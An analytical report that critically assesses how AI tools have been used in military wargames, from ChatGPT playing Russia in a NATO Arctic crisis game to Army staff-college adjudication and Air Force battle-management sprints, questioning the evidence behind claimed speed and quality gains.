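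The kind of omission may also help explain the contrast with George Mason. Evacuation, aid and public messaging belong in almost any crisis plan, and a model trained on many such plans will list them. Connecting a cyberattack to Taiwan requires guessing the attacker's motive. This is only a hypothesis, since there is just one game of each kind.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, the National Security Institute, which ran the George Mason game, invited 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries to play the alliance in an Arctic crisis, while ChatGPT played Russia. The model was an off-the-shelf version that the institute calls ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old by then.

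The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform inside Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, escorted by warships from its Northern Fleet. In each round the countries submitted their own priorities and then had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority. If they failed, NATO as a whole did nothing, though individual countries could still act. A gamemaster checked ChatGPT's moves only for obvious errors and did not rewrite them.

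The institute prompted the model to weigh strategic goals, pressure from Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before announcing one Russian decision. Each institution had a numerical weight, and the Putin regime had the largest. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. NATO's moves could shift the weights slightly, for instance by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's influence after a use of force.

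ChatGPT played Russia with some skill. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Attachés and outside specialists recognised the pattern of ambiguous pressure just below open conflict.

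The faults the reviewers found matter for any adviser that predicts an opponent's next move. Playing Russia, ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat, used a private channel between leaders, or did anything out of proportion. The reviewers thought the real Kremlin swings between restraint and sudden, outsized action, especially when it feels humiliated. An adviser with this bias would make bold plans look safer than they are. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a boarding provokes a violent overreaction and the adviser leaves it out, officials who rely on it may choose to board when they should have waited.

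The prompt was partly at fault. It penalized escalation, which encouraged caution, and it described Russia's institutions but not Putin's temperament or appetite for risk. It also left out Russian military intelligence, which runs many of the country's most aggressive covert operations. A better prompt might fix some of this, but it would add its writers' theory of Putin. An official who then asked the adviser how Moscow would react would largely get that theory back, presented as if it came from an independent source.

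Several attachés also felt that Russia kept up the pressure whatever NATO did. The adjustments to the weights were too small to produce different behaviour. This only makes a game dull, but it comes close to disqualifying an adviser, because officials consult predictions to choose between plans, and a forecast that is the same for every plan gives them no reason to prefer one.

ChatGPT also gave thin reasons for its moves. The prompt asked for a rationale of two or three sentences, and the model mostly described what a move would achieve and did not say which alternatives it had rejected. Officials trying to read Moscow's intentions need to know those alternatives, because they may have to prepare for a move that Russia nearly made.

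ChatGPT also made factual mistakes. In the first turn, it offered Poland preferential terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing the 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. The institute treats this as an error, but it also praises the model for inventing a legal pretext, probably the same one, that the allies struggled to answer. Because a false legal claim is a realistic move for an adversary but a serious failure in an adviser, a model's success as an opponent is poor evidence that it would be a good adviser.

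The attachés and four Russia specialists judged only whether the behaviour looked Russian, and they sometimes disagreed. Nobody knows how Moscow would have responded to the fictional drilling platform, and no human team played Russia for comparison. Mather, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told SIGNAL Media that it is hard to get language models to copy one's own players and much harder to get them to copy an adversary.

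The laboratory is nevertheless preparing to use its AI wargaming tools on secret data about adversaries. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that James Miller, its assistant director for policy and analysis and a former under secretary of defense, said one sponsor was "very keen" to have them on top-secret networks quickly. Miller sees wargames as a help with long-term budgets and also as a way to think up the next move while events are still unfolding, a use that makes the simulated opponent an adviser.

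Even a good forecast may not change a decision. In 1964 senior members of the Johnson administration, including the national security adviser and the director of the CIA, played the Sigma games on Vietnam. A control group of regional and military experts decided how the other side would respond. The games showed that a war would be long and expensive and that step-by-step escalation would not defeat the Viet Cong. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs Stanford's wargaming initiative, told the Hoover Institution that the players recommended that policy anyway.

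### Members of Congress against an AI Beijing

An AI also played the opponent in a Taiwan crisis game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran for members of two House committees on 21 July 2026. The members played the United States, and an AI agent played China. Its makers had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. The scenario began in the summer of 2027 with a Chinese exercise that in effect quarantined Taiwan, while American intelligence saw signs of a coming cyberattack. Members and their staff then had to consider how to respond to AI-backed attacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

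Training on a country's own record is a sensible way to address the vague portrayal of Russia in the Arctic game. But the record includes only operations that somebody detected, and none of them took place during a war over Taiwan, so it is least informative about the situation the game is meant to explore.

In a statement published as the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), Representative McCaul called for treating cyber as a front line of war and for a decisive American lead in AI. Members learned about the threat from the game, but it did not test whether an AI adviser would have helped them respond. No public report from 2026 appears to describe a crisis game that compared serving officials who had such an adviser with officials who had none.

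### Randomly assigning experienced players

In early 2023, CSIS showed that a game with experienced people can have a proper comparison group. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, 2024) reports two exercises that tested whether a rival's use of AI makes a crisis more dangerous. They had 29 players in all, each with at least ten years in national security.

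Players advised Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a nuclear power. The organisers invented the countries so that players would not fall back on opinions about China or Russia. They randomly split the players between two rooms and gave both the same briefing packet, except that the intelligence estimate described Purple State's AI capabilities in one room but left them unknown in the other.

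Purple State's moves followed a script, which the players did not know. In round one, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, six each for diplomacy, information, military force and economics. In round two, Purple State hit an Orange airfield and naval base, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In round three, it struck Green State's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In rounds two and three, players picked a military response, chose which part of Purple State's military network to hit, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

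Most comparisons between the room that knew the rival's AI capabilities and the room that did not showed no statistically significant difference. Players in both rooms combined diplomacy with other tools and rated nuclear risk similarly. The exception was round three, when the uninformed players chose heavier conventional strikes and argued for escalating in order to de-escalate, while the informed players kept their strikes limited. There was a hint of the same pattern in round one, when players chose the mildest type of response ten times in the informed room and four times in the other.

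The sample is too small to support CSIS's reading of the results as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. Under the usual conventions, a comparison of two groups with *n* independent players each can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. With 14 or 15 players per group, that is roughly one standard deviation, which would put the average member of one group above about 85 per cent of the other. Smaller effects, including ones that would matter greatly in a nuclear crisis, would usually go undetected. Players in the same room also talked to each other, so their choices were not fully independent and the comparison was less sensitive than this calculation implies.

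The one significant result could be due to chance, because CSIS reports six main comparisons. If AI knowledge made no difference and the six tests were independent, there would still be about a 26 per cent chance of at least one result being significant at the 5 per cent level. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they need more observations, a wider range of players and more levels of AI capability.

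The experiment's design is more useful than its findings for studying AI advisers, because it varied what players knew about the other side's AI but gave none of them an AI assistant. The same set-up could give every room the same intelligence estimate and only one room an assistant. The scripted enemy would suit such a trial because nothing overheard in one room could change its moves. Expert markers could score the plans without knowing which room they came from.

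Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a 2026 policy brief, concedes that existing pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" and asks the Pentagon to run every major AI-enabled wargame with and without the tools. Scale AI sells an AI assistant, Donovan, and could profit from the "aggressive" expansion of AI wargaming that the brief also calls for, but the trials could just as easily make its product look bad.

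It is hard to recruit enough players for these experiments. An assistant advises a team, so the team is the natural unit to count, and 29 players make only five or six teams. Schneider's first series of crisis games, on cyber operations and nuclear command, drew 580 players in about 115 teams over three years. With half the teams in each group, a study of that size could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Schneider has also found that expertise matters less the more a game depends on broad strategy, and that undergraduates often play such games much as senior practitioners do. Recruiting undergraduates would be easier, but they might use an AI adviser differently from practitioners.

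## Officers planning military operations with AI support

Staff colleges have the players that crisis researchers struggle to recruit, because their students plan and wargame military operations as coursework. On 12 November 2025, 32 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College, a school for mid-career officers, wargamed a campaign while an AI system estimated the results of their moves. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by two instructors and four students for Small Wars Journal, describes the exercise. Other planning teams wargamed by hand in the same period, so the exercise had a comparison group, unlike most of the crisis games.

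A planning staff does a different job from a president's advisers. It starts with a mission, drafts courses of action, and tests each one by talking through its own action, the enemy's reaction and its own counteraction. Doing this by hand is slow because someone has to work out the result of every clash before the next turn can start.

### How one turn worked

The students played the staff of a joint task force in the Indo-Pacific, under an imaginary four-star commander. A rival of similar strength was using missiles and other weapons to keep American forces out of the area. The task force had to break through these defenses and reopen the sea routes while the rival attacked its supplies and computer networks. Two staff groups of 16 spent three days developing courses of action before the wargame began.

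Each turn followed the same steps:

1. The staff sections entered their moves in a shared spreadsheet. Every row began with the same five items: phase, map grid, unit, task and purpose.
2. One officer submitted the rows to the AI with a short prompt.
3. The AI returned a report of 800 to 1,200 words. It contained a narrative, a table of losses with probabilities, new positions, fuel and supply levels, new intelligence, and suggestions for what the commander most needed to find out.
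4. The officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the report, ask for clarification and correct estimates they did not believe.
5. They entered the next moves.

The AI was a language model working through Vantage, the Army's data platform. It was given the scenario, US doctrine, handbooks on the enemy and tables of missile effects. It mostly predicted results and flagged shortfalls, and it produced the enemy's reactions for the officers to review. It did not choose the plan, so its role was closer to an umpire's than an adviser's, although warnings about shortages are also useful advice.

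The human check was very short. In 90 seconds most people can read less than half of the shortest report. The organisers count 100 to 200 pieces of data in each report, so 16 officers dividing up the data would have had 5 to 15 seconds for each piece. That may be enough for a logistics officer to notice an odd fuel figure, but not to look it up. The officers could have read more outside the huddle, since a whole turn averaged 15 to 25 minutes.

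### Nine turns or four and a half

The organisers report that the two groups completed a total of nine full turns in under three hours, covering a main plan and an alternative, plus a shorter branch in which chemical, biological or radiological contamination hit a supply hub. Teams working by hand finished at most two turns, and many finished only one. The organisers put the gain at a factor of five.

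That figure is hard to reproduce. If the nine turns are the total for two groups playing separately, each group played about 4.5 turns, or 2.25 to 4.5 times as many as a team working by hand.

The groups may instead have played all nine turns together. The organisers mention a sixth turn, which neither group would have reached if they had split the turns evenly and numbered them separately. A photograph shows officers from both groups reviewing the AI's output together, and nine turns of 15 to 20 minutes would just fit into three hours. If they played together, the AI-supported team played 4.5 to 9 times as many turns as a team without AI, but it also had 32 people. If the other teams had 16 members each, the AI-supported team would again have played 2.25 to 4.5 times as many turns per officer.

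A gain of at least double is believable, because much of the work in adjudication is arithmetic and writing, which a language model does in seconds. But the three hours don't include preparation. Instructors completed formal training the week before, students had a two-hour class, and together they built the AI agent, the spreadsheet and the prompts. The organisers estimate that another team would need three to five days to set up the same system, which is worthwhile for a headquarters that wargames every month but not for a single afternoon.

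The organisers also do not explain how the college decided which students used AI. If the keenest or most technically able students used it, some of the gain came from the students rather than the AI. The organisers say all the students were new to building AI agents, but two of the four student authors were Army signal officers and one was a simulations officer.

### What the later turns revealed

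Adding turns to a wargame is useful only if the later turns show something that the early ones could not. Supply shortages are the clearest case because they build up over time. Suppose a base starts with 100 units of fuel, receives 10 per turn and uses 25. It has 70 units left after two turns and 10 after six, and it runs out in the seventh. A staff that plays all seven turns will run into the shortage, though one that stops after two can still find it by projecting the figures forward.

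In turn 6, the AI reported a critical fuel shortfall at a staging base that the students responsible for supply had not noticed. This is the best concrete example from the exercise, and the students' oversight resembles the omissions at George Mason. A real headquarters that found the gap on a map could move a tanker before anyone ran out of fuel.

However, the AI inferred the shortage from fuel levels that it had updated itself every turn. If it had overestimated consumption in turn 4, it would have raised a false alarm in turn 6 just as confidently. The organisers do not report whether the supply team recalculated the figures or whether the teams without AI found the same shortage. Most of those teams may not have played far enough to encounter it.

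The organisers also claim that students with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and branches (variations of the plan for particular events) than the others. They give no scoring method, so it is unclear who counted, whether the counters knew which teams had AI, and whether risks listed by the AI counted as the students' own. A 1,000-word report every turn would also make padding easy.

Even if the figure is right, it implies that the extra turns brought diminishing returns and that useful findings increased much less than speed. A team that played 2.25 to 4.5 times as many turns and found 1.4 times as many risks found only about a third to two-thirds as many risks per turn. This is what one would expect if the early turns expose the obvious problems.

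Senior observers judged the final plans comparable to those of an experienced theatre-level headquarters. The organisers do not name the observers or describe a blind comparison with the plans of teams without AI. The students had also spent three days on their plans before the AI made any estimates.

### Hundreds of estimates from one model

According to the organisers, the AI ran hundreds of random trials inside each turn, making nine turns equivalent to 900 played by hand. This is the weakest of their claims. Random trials, often called Monte Carlo simulation, can show how much results might vary if the assumptions are correct, but not whether an assumption is wrong.

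If an estimate is wrong by *b* on average and single trials have a standard deviation of *s*, the typical error after averaging *n* trials is √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). In the organisers' example, an engagement destroys 25 per cent of American surface ships on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true average were 40 per cent, *b* would be 15 points. Averaging 100 trials would reduce the typical error only from 15.8 points to 15.0, but it would make the wrong answer look much more certain.

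The AI made a systematic error of this kind. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, so the officers had to raise the enemy's lethality. They checked its results against tables that gave each missile a 10 to 38 per cent chance of destroying its target, depending on the target. At those rates, a salvo of 20 missiles would score between 2 and 8 hits, and a salvo of 40 between 4 and 15. The tables could not correct an estimate that started with too few missiles, so someone in the room had to know how many the enemy could launch.

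Wargamers call this kind of optimism "Blue bias", because American forces are usually blue on the map. It is more dangerous than random error because a staff that rehearses nine times against a feeble enemy may grow more confident in a bad plan. ChatGPT showed a similar flaw in the Arctic game, where it portrayed Russia as restrained. The students caught some of the optimism, but the organisers can report only the errors that somebody noticed. They could estimate how many went unnoticed by planting mistakes in the AI's reports and counting how many the huddles caught.

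Repeated estimates also cannot replace more games, in which people might choose differently. Practitioners from the Naval War College made a related point in War on the Rocks. They welcomed many uses of technology in wargames but rejected the idea that more technology necessarily makes the analysis more rigorous.

### Structured inputs and simple orders

The organisers say their results depended on five conditions. The standard spreadsheet let the AI read the moves without ambiguity. A lettered and numbered grid over the map made up for language models' poor sense of distance and position. Doctrine and the missile tables gave the officers something to check the estimates against, and the organisers had tested the prompts and report templates beforehand. Students and instructors had also trained to use the system and overrule it. In earlier attempts without these elements, the AI had favoured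 the American side or lost track of the situation.

The AI could hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the officers had to brief it again during play when it reached that limit. They also had to make it follow the rule that supply bases stay where they are unless somebody orders them to move.

Since the students used all five conditions together, their exercise cannot show which ones mattered. Another staff group at the college tested one of them by changing the prompt, and an instructor and two students described the experiment in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal. For the first course of action, the group gave the AI a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action by type. The results consistently favoured the group's own side, and the group often had to intervene. For the second, the group ran two copies of the AI in parallel, one with the detailed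 prompt and the other with only the main effort and key tasks. The group found the results from the shorter prompt far more realistic.

This finding is compatible with the advice to structure the inputs, because structured inputs can still be short, like a row in the strictly formatted November spreadsheet. The group suspected that too much detail constrained the AI's reasoning. A prompt that contains many friendly actions and almost nothing about the enemy may also lead the AI to an answer in which the friendly side does well. Giving both sides equal detail would help to separate these explanations. The same students wrote the prompts and judged the realism, so the finding is worth testing with other staffs but is not yet a rule.

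In the third turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five defending companies. The AI estimated that the friendly side would keep 75 per cent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 per cent, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked why, the AI cited the aircraft and artillery that the plan made fully available. The staff realised they had been assuming, without saying so, that this support would achieve little, and they reran the turn with weaker support.

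| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This shows only that the model's estimates moved in a sensible direction when the support changed, although the group concluded that it proved the AI's original logic sound. Estimates can be consistent and still favor the AI's own side too much in all four cases. The five-point gap between weaker artillery and weaker air support could also be due to chance if the staff ran each version only once.

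The benefit to the staff does not depend on those numbers. They had disagreed with the AI because of an assumption they had not written down, and once they saw it, they could decide whether the aircraft would really arrive. This is probably the most persuasive case in either experiment for rehearsing extra turns. The staff replayed the same turn under different assumptions and compared the results to see which support the plan depended on. A staff working by hand could do the same, but at one or two turns in three hours, it would rarely have time.

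### NATO's experiments

On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested language models in a three-phase wargame called "Frontlines of Rasputitsa". In the first phase, the AI played the whole game without people. The centre reported that the AI told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the second, people played with AI help, and the AI was good at teaching the rules but poor at applying them accurately. For the third, the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format, and the AI followed them much better and explained its rulings more clearly.

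The first phase is a reason to read an AI's account of a battle with care, because a fluent narrative can hide an illegal move, such as a unit crossing a river it cannot cross. The reports in the American exercise also included a narrative, so they may have had the same problem. The third phase supports the American organisers' emphasis on structure, but the centre published no figures and no group played without AI. The third phase was also the players' second attempt at playing with AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

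*NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (Magnuson, 2026) reported that the alliance had used AI to help organise a major exercise for the first time, on a small scale, and that its leaders wanted to use it more.

In September 2025 another NATO-affiliated body, the Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence in Slovenia, did compare play with and without an AI adviser. Participants replayed a historical battle, and the adviser was a chatbot that helped them analyse the situation and explore courses of action. They used ordinary infantry on the first day and mountain troops on the second, and on the third the organisers added air, sea, cyber and space operations. The organisers assessed the speed and quality of decisions and whether the players met the victory conditions.

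The Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence's *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI* reports that the chatbot significantly improved the outcomes and that a model adapted to mountain warfare gave better recommendations than a general one, but it contains no scores. The centre lists the game without AI first on both days, so the participants probably knew the battle better each time they played it with the chatbot, which should have improved their results even without its help.

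The centre may already have the data to check this. By the second day the participants had played the battle twice and had better troops for the terrain. If they still did worse without the chatbot that day than they had with it on the first day, practice could not explain the difference. A future trial could avoid the problem by having half the players start with the chatbot.

### Global 21 and the work behind a fast turn

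The Naval War College's Global 21 was a much larger game. More than 700 people took part over nine days of 20 hours each, in support of the US Pacific Fleet. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes what the college learned. It uses the term "super intelligence" for the AI tools, which were ordinary language models and similar systems. The Trump administration recently adopted that term for AI in official documents, as MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* explains.

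Analysts used the AI tools in Global 21 to study the game, not to advise the players. While the game was still running, they fed the tools data from it and asked for findings on its research questions. They kept the AI's findings separate from their own, then compared the two. The tools struggled to recognise which player decisions mattered, combine information from different kinds of sources, and pick out important developments in a complicated battle. Compton and colleagues think the tools are improving but cannot yet handle such a complex game.

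It is hard to know whether a decision mattered because an analyst has to judge what would have happened without it. If an admiral sends a supply ship south on day two and a squadron runs short of missiles on day six, the evidence connecting them may be spread across an order, a conversation and a simulation log that nobody has compared. In the Army exercise, the AI worked from one spreadsheet and a few turns, and the shortage it found appeared as a falling number. Success at that task is little evidence that an AI adviser could show a president which choice in a long crisis was the turning point.

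More exact adjudication also created extra work in Global 21. The college used a detailed simulation to help determine when forces found and tracked some of the ships at sea. The simulation needed exact positions, timings, speeds and salvo sizes, but the commanders in the game were making broader decisions. A few players therefore served as "Battle Watch" officers, who filled in the tactical choices while the simulation ran. Analysts then had to separate these choices from the commanders' own.

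The simulation and the AI tools together required more computers, space and specialist staff. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to shape the game around the software, for example by building every turn around a model that takes an hour to run. The Army students played fast turns partly because their language model produced an estimate, while the Navy's simulation followed individual ships. A staff may do best to use many quick, rough turns to find the doubtful points and save the slower, detailed simulation for those.

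### Taking the tools to a headquarters

The Army is also developing AI that drafts the plans. Its research laboratory took a tool called COA-GPT to an experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. Leaders can draw on a shared map to show the AI what they want, which addresses the same weakness as the students' grid. The Army's account, DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it gives no measured comparison. The Air Force did time people against machines in its 2025 sprints, as described in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*.

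On 20 October 2026 the Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested new AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners. An operational corps is a more realistic setting than a classroom, and a multinational staff adds problems of language and access to data. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, which discusses the test, gives no times, scores or comparison with a staff that lacked the tools, so it doesn't show that the corps planned better with AI.

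The article's main concern is that officers could mistake an exercise event for a real one, a risk that grows as exercises move onto the systems headquarters use for real operations. Suppose an exercise includes an invented missile strike. One AI assistant summarises it, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the label "exercise" is lost along the way, an officer sees three reports that agree and may take them for independent confirmation of a real attack.

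People have confused simulated attacks with real ones without AI. On 9 November 1979, somebody mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review recommends that exercise directors test for the same failure by removing a label or sending a simulated order towards a protected live system. It also recommends that they record what the system blocked and what reached a person.

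## Timed comparisons of human and AI plans in air battle management

Air battle managers sit at radar screens and decide which aircraft should deal with which target, threat or emergency. Many of these decisions can be checked, for example by working out whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach its target. Decisions in a national crisis, such as the George Mason deputies' choice to leave Kinmen and Matsu undefended, seldom can be. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments on checkable, tactical problems, in which it timed people and AI tools and judged whether their plans would work.

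The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They scored plan quality as well as planning speed, which the staff college exercise did only loosely. A high score is evidence that a tool can match a weapon to a target, but little evidence that it could advise a president on whether to attack.

### What the battle managers had to do

Each sprint ran for two weeks in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, which tries out new command software, hosted the sprints with the team developing the Air Force's part of a shared military command network. Software companies built the tools on site alongside a team of military coders. Four companies came to the first sprint in April, and six came to each of the next two, in July and September. American battle managers used the tools in all three sprints, joined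 by Canadians in the first and by Canadian and British operators in the third.

The sprints follow a model by Jonathan Zall, an Air Force colonel. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), the model splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management. Each sprint covered one of the 13. In the first, crews identified what they could do about something on the map, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. In the second, they chose the best available weapon for a target. In the third, they planned a full course of action around that choice, including the refuelling, jamming and intelligence aircraft it needed.

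The second task could require coordinating several aircraft. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, described needing a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link. The software read each order as it came in and ranked the options in the area, often with reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

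The problems in the third sprint included rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electronic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. The drifting ship resembles the opening of the George Mason crisis, but the battle managers worked out which forces could protect the ship, while the deputies in that crisis had to decide how much risk of war to accept to protect it.

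Crews first played a baseline scenario with their usual tools. The companies watched, wrote software and tested it in practice runs with the battle managers beside them. At the end, the crews played similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools. This is a better comparison than most crisis games offer, but by then the crews had spent up to two weeks on similar problems. No crew seems to have repeated the exercise without the tools, so the sprints do not show how much of any change in performance came from the software and how much from practice.

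The Air Force marked the plans. It has not published the marking criteria, the number of plans or whether the markers knew which plans came from software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that the squadron analysed the results and passed them to the team that had led the sprints. The squadron's commander at the time, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, said the aim was to prove "simply that the process was better". There is little room for generous marking on fuel and range, but more on whether a plan fits the commander's intent, where an outside marker would have been useful.

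### People alone, software alone, people with software

Although the sprints are named after human-machine teaming, most of the published figures describe software working alone.

| Sprint | Published result | Who was scored |
|---|---|---|
| First | Decisions seven times faster | People using the tools |
| First | More than twice as many problems answered | Software alone |
| First | Three times as many valid solutions | Software alone |
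| Second | Recommendations in under ten seconds | Software alone |
| Second | 30 times more options | Software alone |
| Second | 70% of recommendations valid | One company's software alone |
| Third | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | People alone |
| Third | Under one minute | Software alone |
| Third | 97% workable | The best tool alone |

The figures for the first sprint come from an Air Force press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The seven-fold gain is the only measured result of 2025 for people using the tools. Christopher Cannon, the colonel in charge, also said that the software's errors were on a par with people's, but the Air Force did not publish the human error rate, so it is unclear how reassuring this is. The count of valid solutions is also ambiguous. Software that answers twice as many problems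 and finds three times as many valid solutions has found about one and a half times as many per problem, and some of those may be small variations on one idea.

For the second sprint, the Air Force and its officers gave different figures for the same gain. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force as saying that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten. That makes the AI 120 times faster at finishing a set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. Ten plans is also only about three times as many as three, far below the 30-fold increase in options. The officers were probably counting different things.

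Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A battle manager who spent a full hour reviewing one company's solutions would have about 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice people would read only the top of the ranked list. The useful test is therefore whether the first two or three suggestions work, but the Air Force did not score those separately.

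The 70 per cent figure is for a single company's tool. The Air Force said that one change to the company's algorithm would have raised the figure above 90 per cent, but this is an estimate, not a result from the sprint.

### The best of seven teams

In the third sprint, people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were workable. The AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them produced options that were 97 per cent workable, the Air Force reported in *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. These figures compare people's typical performance with the software's best.

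Seven teams built tools, but the Air Force did not publish scores for the six other than the best one. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reported only that at least one tool was both faster and more accurate than the people. If the other six had matched the people's accuracy of 48 per cent, the seven would have averaged 55 per cent. The fastest tool may not have been the most accurate, since Ohlund described the systems as "up to" 90 per cent faster and gave the 97 per cent accuracy figure for the best one.

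Picking the tool with the highest score also rewards luck. If all seven tools were equally good, with 70 per cent of their plans workable in the long run, and the Air Force marked 30 plans from each, the best score would be about 81 per cent on average. Luck of that size would not explain a score of 97 per cent, but it is a reason to expect the winning tool to do somewhat worse next time.

People and machines received the same package of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the winning company had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent therefore partly reflects careful human work on the inputs, like the structured spreadsheet at the staff college.

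The organisers deliberately put the human planners at a disadvantage and under pressure. Most had trained for air operations but had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners could not use their normal classified systems. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best tools kept all of it.

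A practised crew doing familiar work on its own systems would probably have scored well above 48 per cent. But a crisis staff also has to absorb unfamiliar material quickly, and a tool that reliably keeps track of the briefing papers would help.

### Minutes per workable plan

The time needed to produce a workable plan combines speed and accuracy in one measure. If the people in the third sprint produced one plan every 19 minutes, they needed about 40 minutes (19 ÷ 0.48) for each workable plan, since 48 per cent of their plans were workable. The best tool took a minute per plan and 97 per cent of its plans were workable, so it needed about one minute for each workable plan.

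That forty-fold advantage shrinks once somebody has to read the plan. If an officer spends five minutes checking each one and never makes a mistake, the best tool needs (1 + 5) ÷ 0.97, or about six minutes, and is six times faster than the people. The table extends the calculation to longer checks and to a weaker tool. The weaker tool's 70 per cent comes from the second sprint, where the task was different, so that column is only an illustration.

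| Time to check each plan | Best tool (97% workable) | Weaker tool (70% workable) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 44 minutes |

With a half-hour check, the weaker tool is slower than people working alone at 40 minutes.

This comparison is a little unfair to the software, because someone has to check the human plans too. With the same five-minute check, people need 24 ÷ 0.48, or 50 minutes, and the best tool is eight times faster. As checks get longer, the time saved in drafting matters less, and the tool's advantage falls towards 0.97 ÷ 0.48, or about two, which comes entirely from its greater accuracy.

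Assuming that people produced one plan in 19 minutes favours the software. In the second sprint, they produced three plans in 16 minutes. If they also produced three in the 19 minutes of the third sprint, they needed only 13 minutes per workable plan, and the best tool was about twice as fast, including a five-minute check.

Real checkers also miss some bad plans. Suppose an officer catches only half of them, and each one that gets through wastes an hour. Out of 100 plans from the weaker tool, 30 are bad and 15 get through. Drafting and checking take 600 minutes and the failures waste another 900, so each of the 70 workable plans takes about 21 minutes, compared with nine if the officer caught every bad plan. With the best tool, only one or two bad plans in 100 get through, so the time per workable plan rises from six minutes to seven.

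Under the same rules, the crews from the third sprint would need 83 minutes, far longer than either tool. A practised crew with 90 per cent of its plans workable would need 30 minutes. If the weaker tool's mistakes were too subtle for the officer to catch any, it would need 34 minutes, longer than the practised crew. The case for the software therefore depends heavily on how many bad plans a checker can catch. The Air Force has not published that figure or how long the checks took.

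### Plans that looked right

General Claude said that the AI's plans in the second sprint "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor that the software had matched to a target without allowing for cloud. Such a plan doesn't look wrong, because the weapon suits the target and may well be in range. The plan leaves out the weather, so the reader has to think of it.

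The organisers were partly at fault. Finney told DefenseScoop that some tools had produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data. A person would have considered the weather without being told to. Claude said that the two-week schedule had also left no time to build in checks and balances, and expected later versions to do better.

Ohlund later said that the team saw no hallucinations in the third sprint. This does not contradict Claude, because a plan can be unworkable without containing a false statement. Three per cent of the best tool's plans were unworkable, and nobody has published the figure for the other tools.

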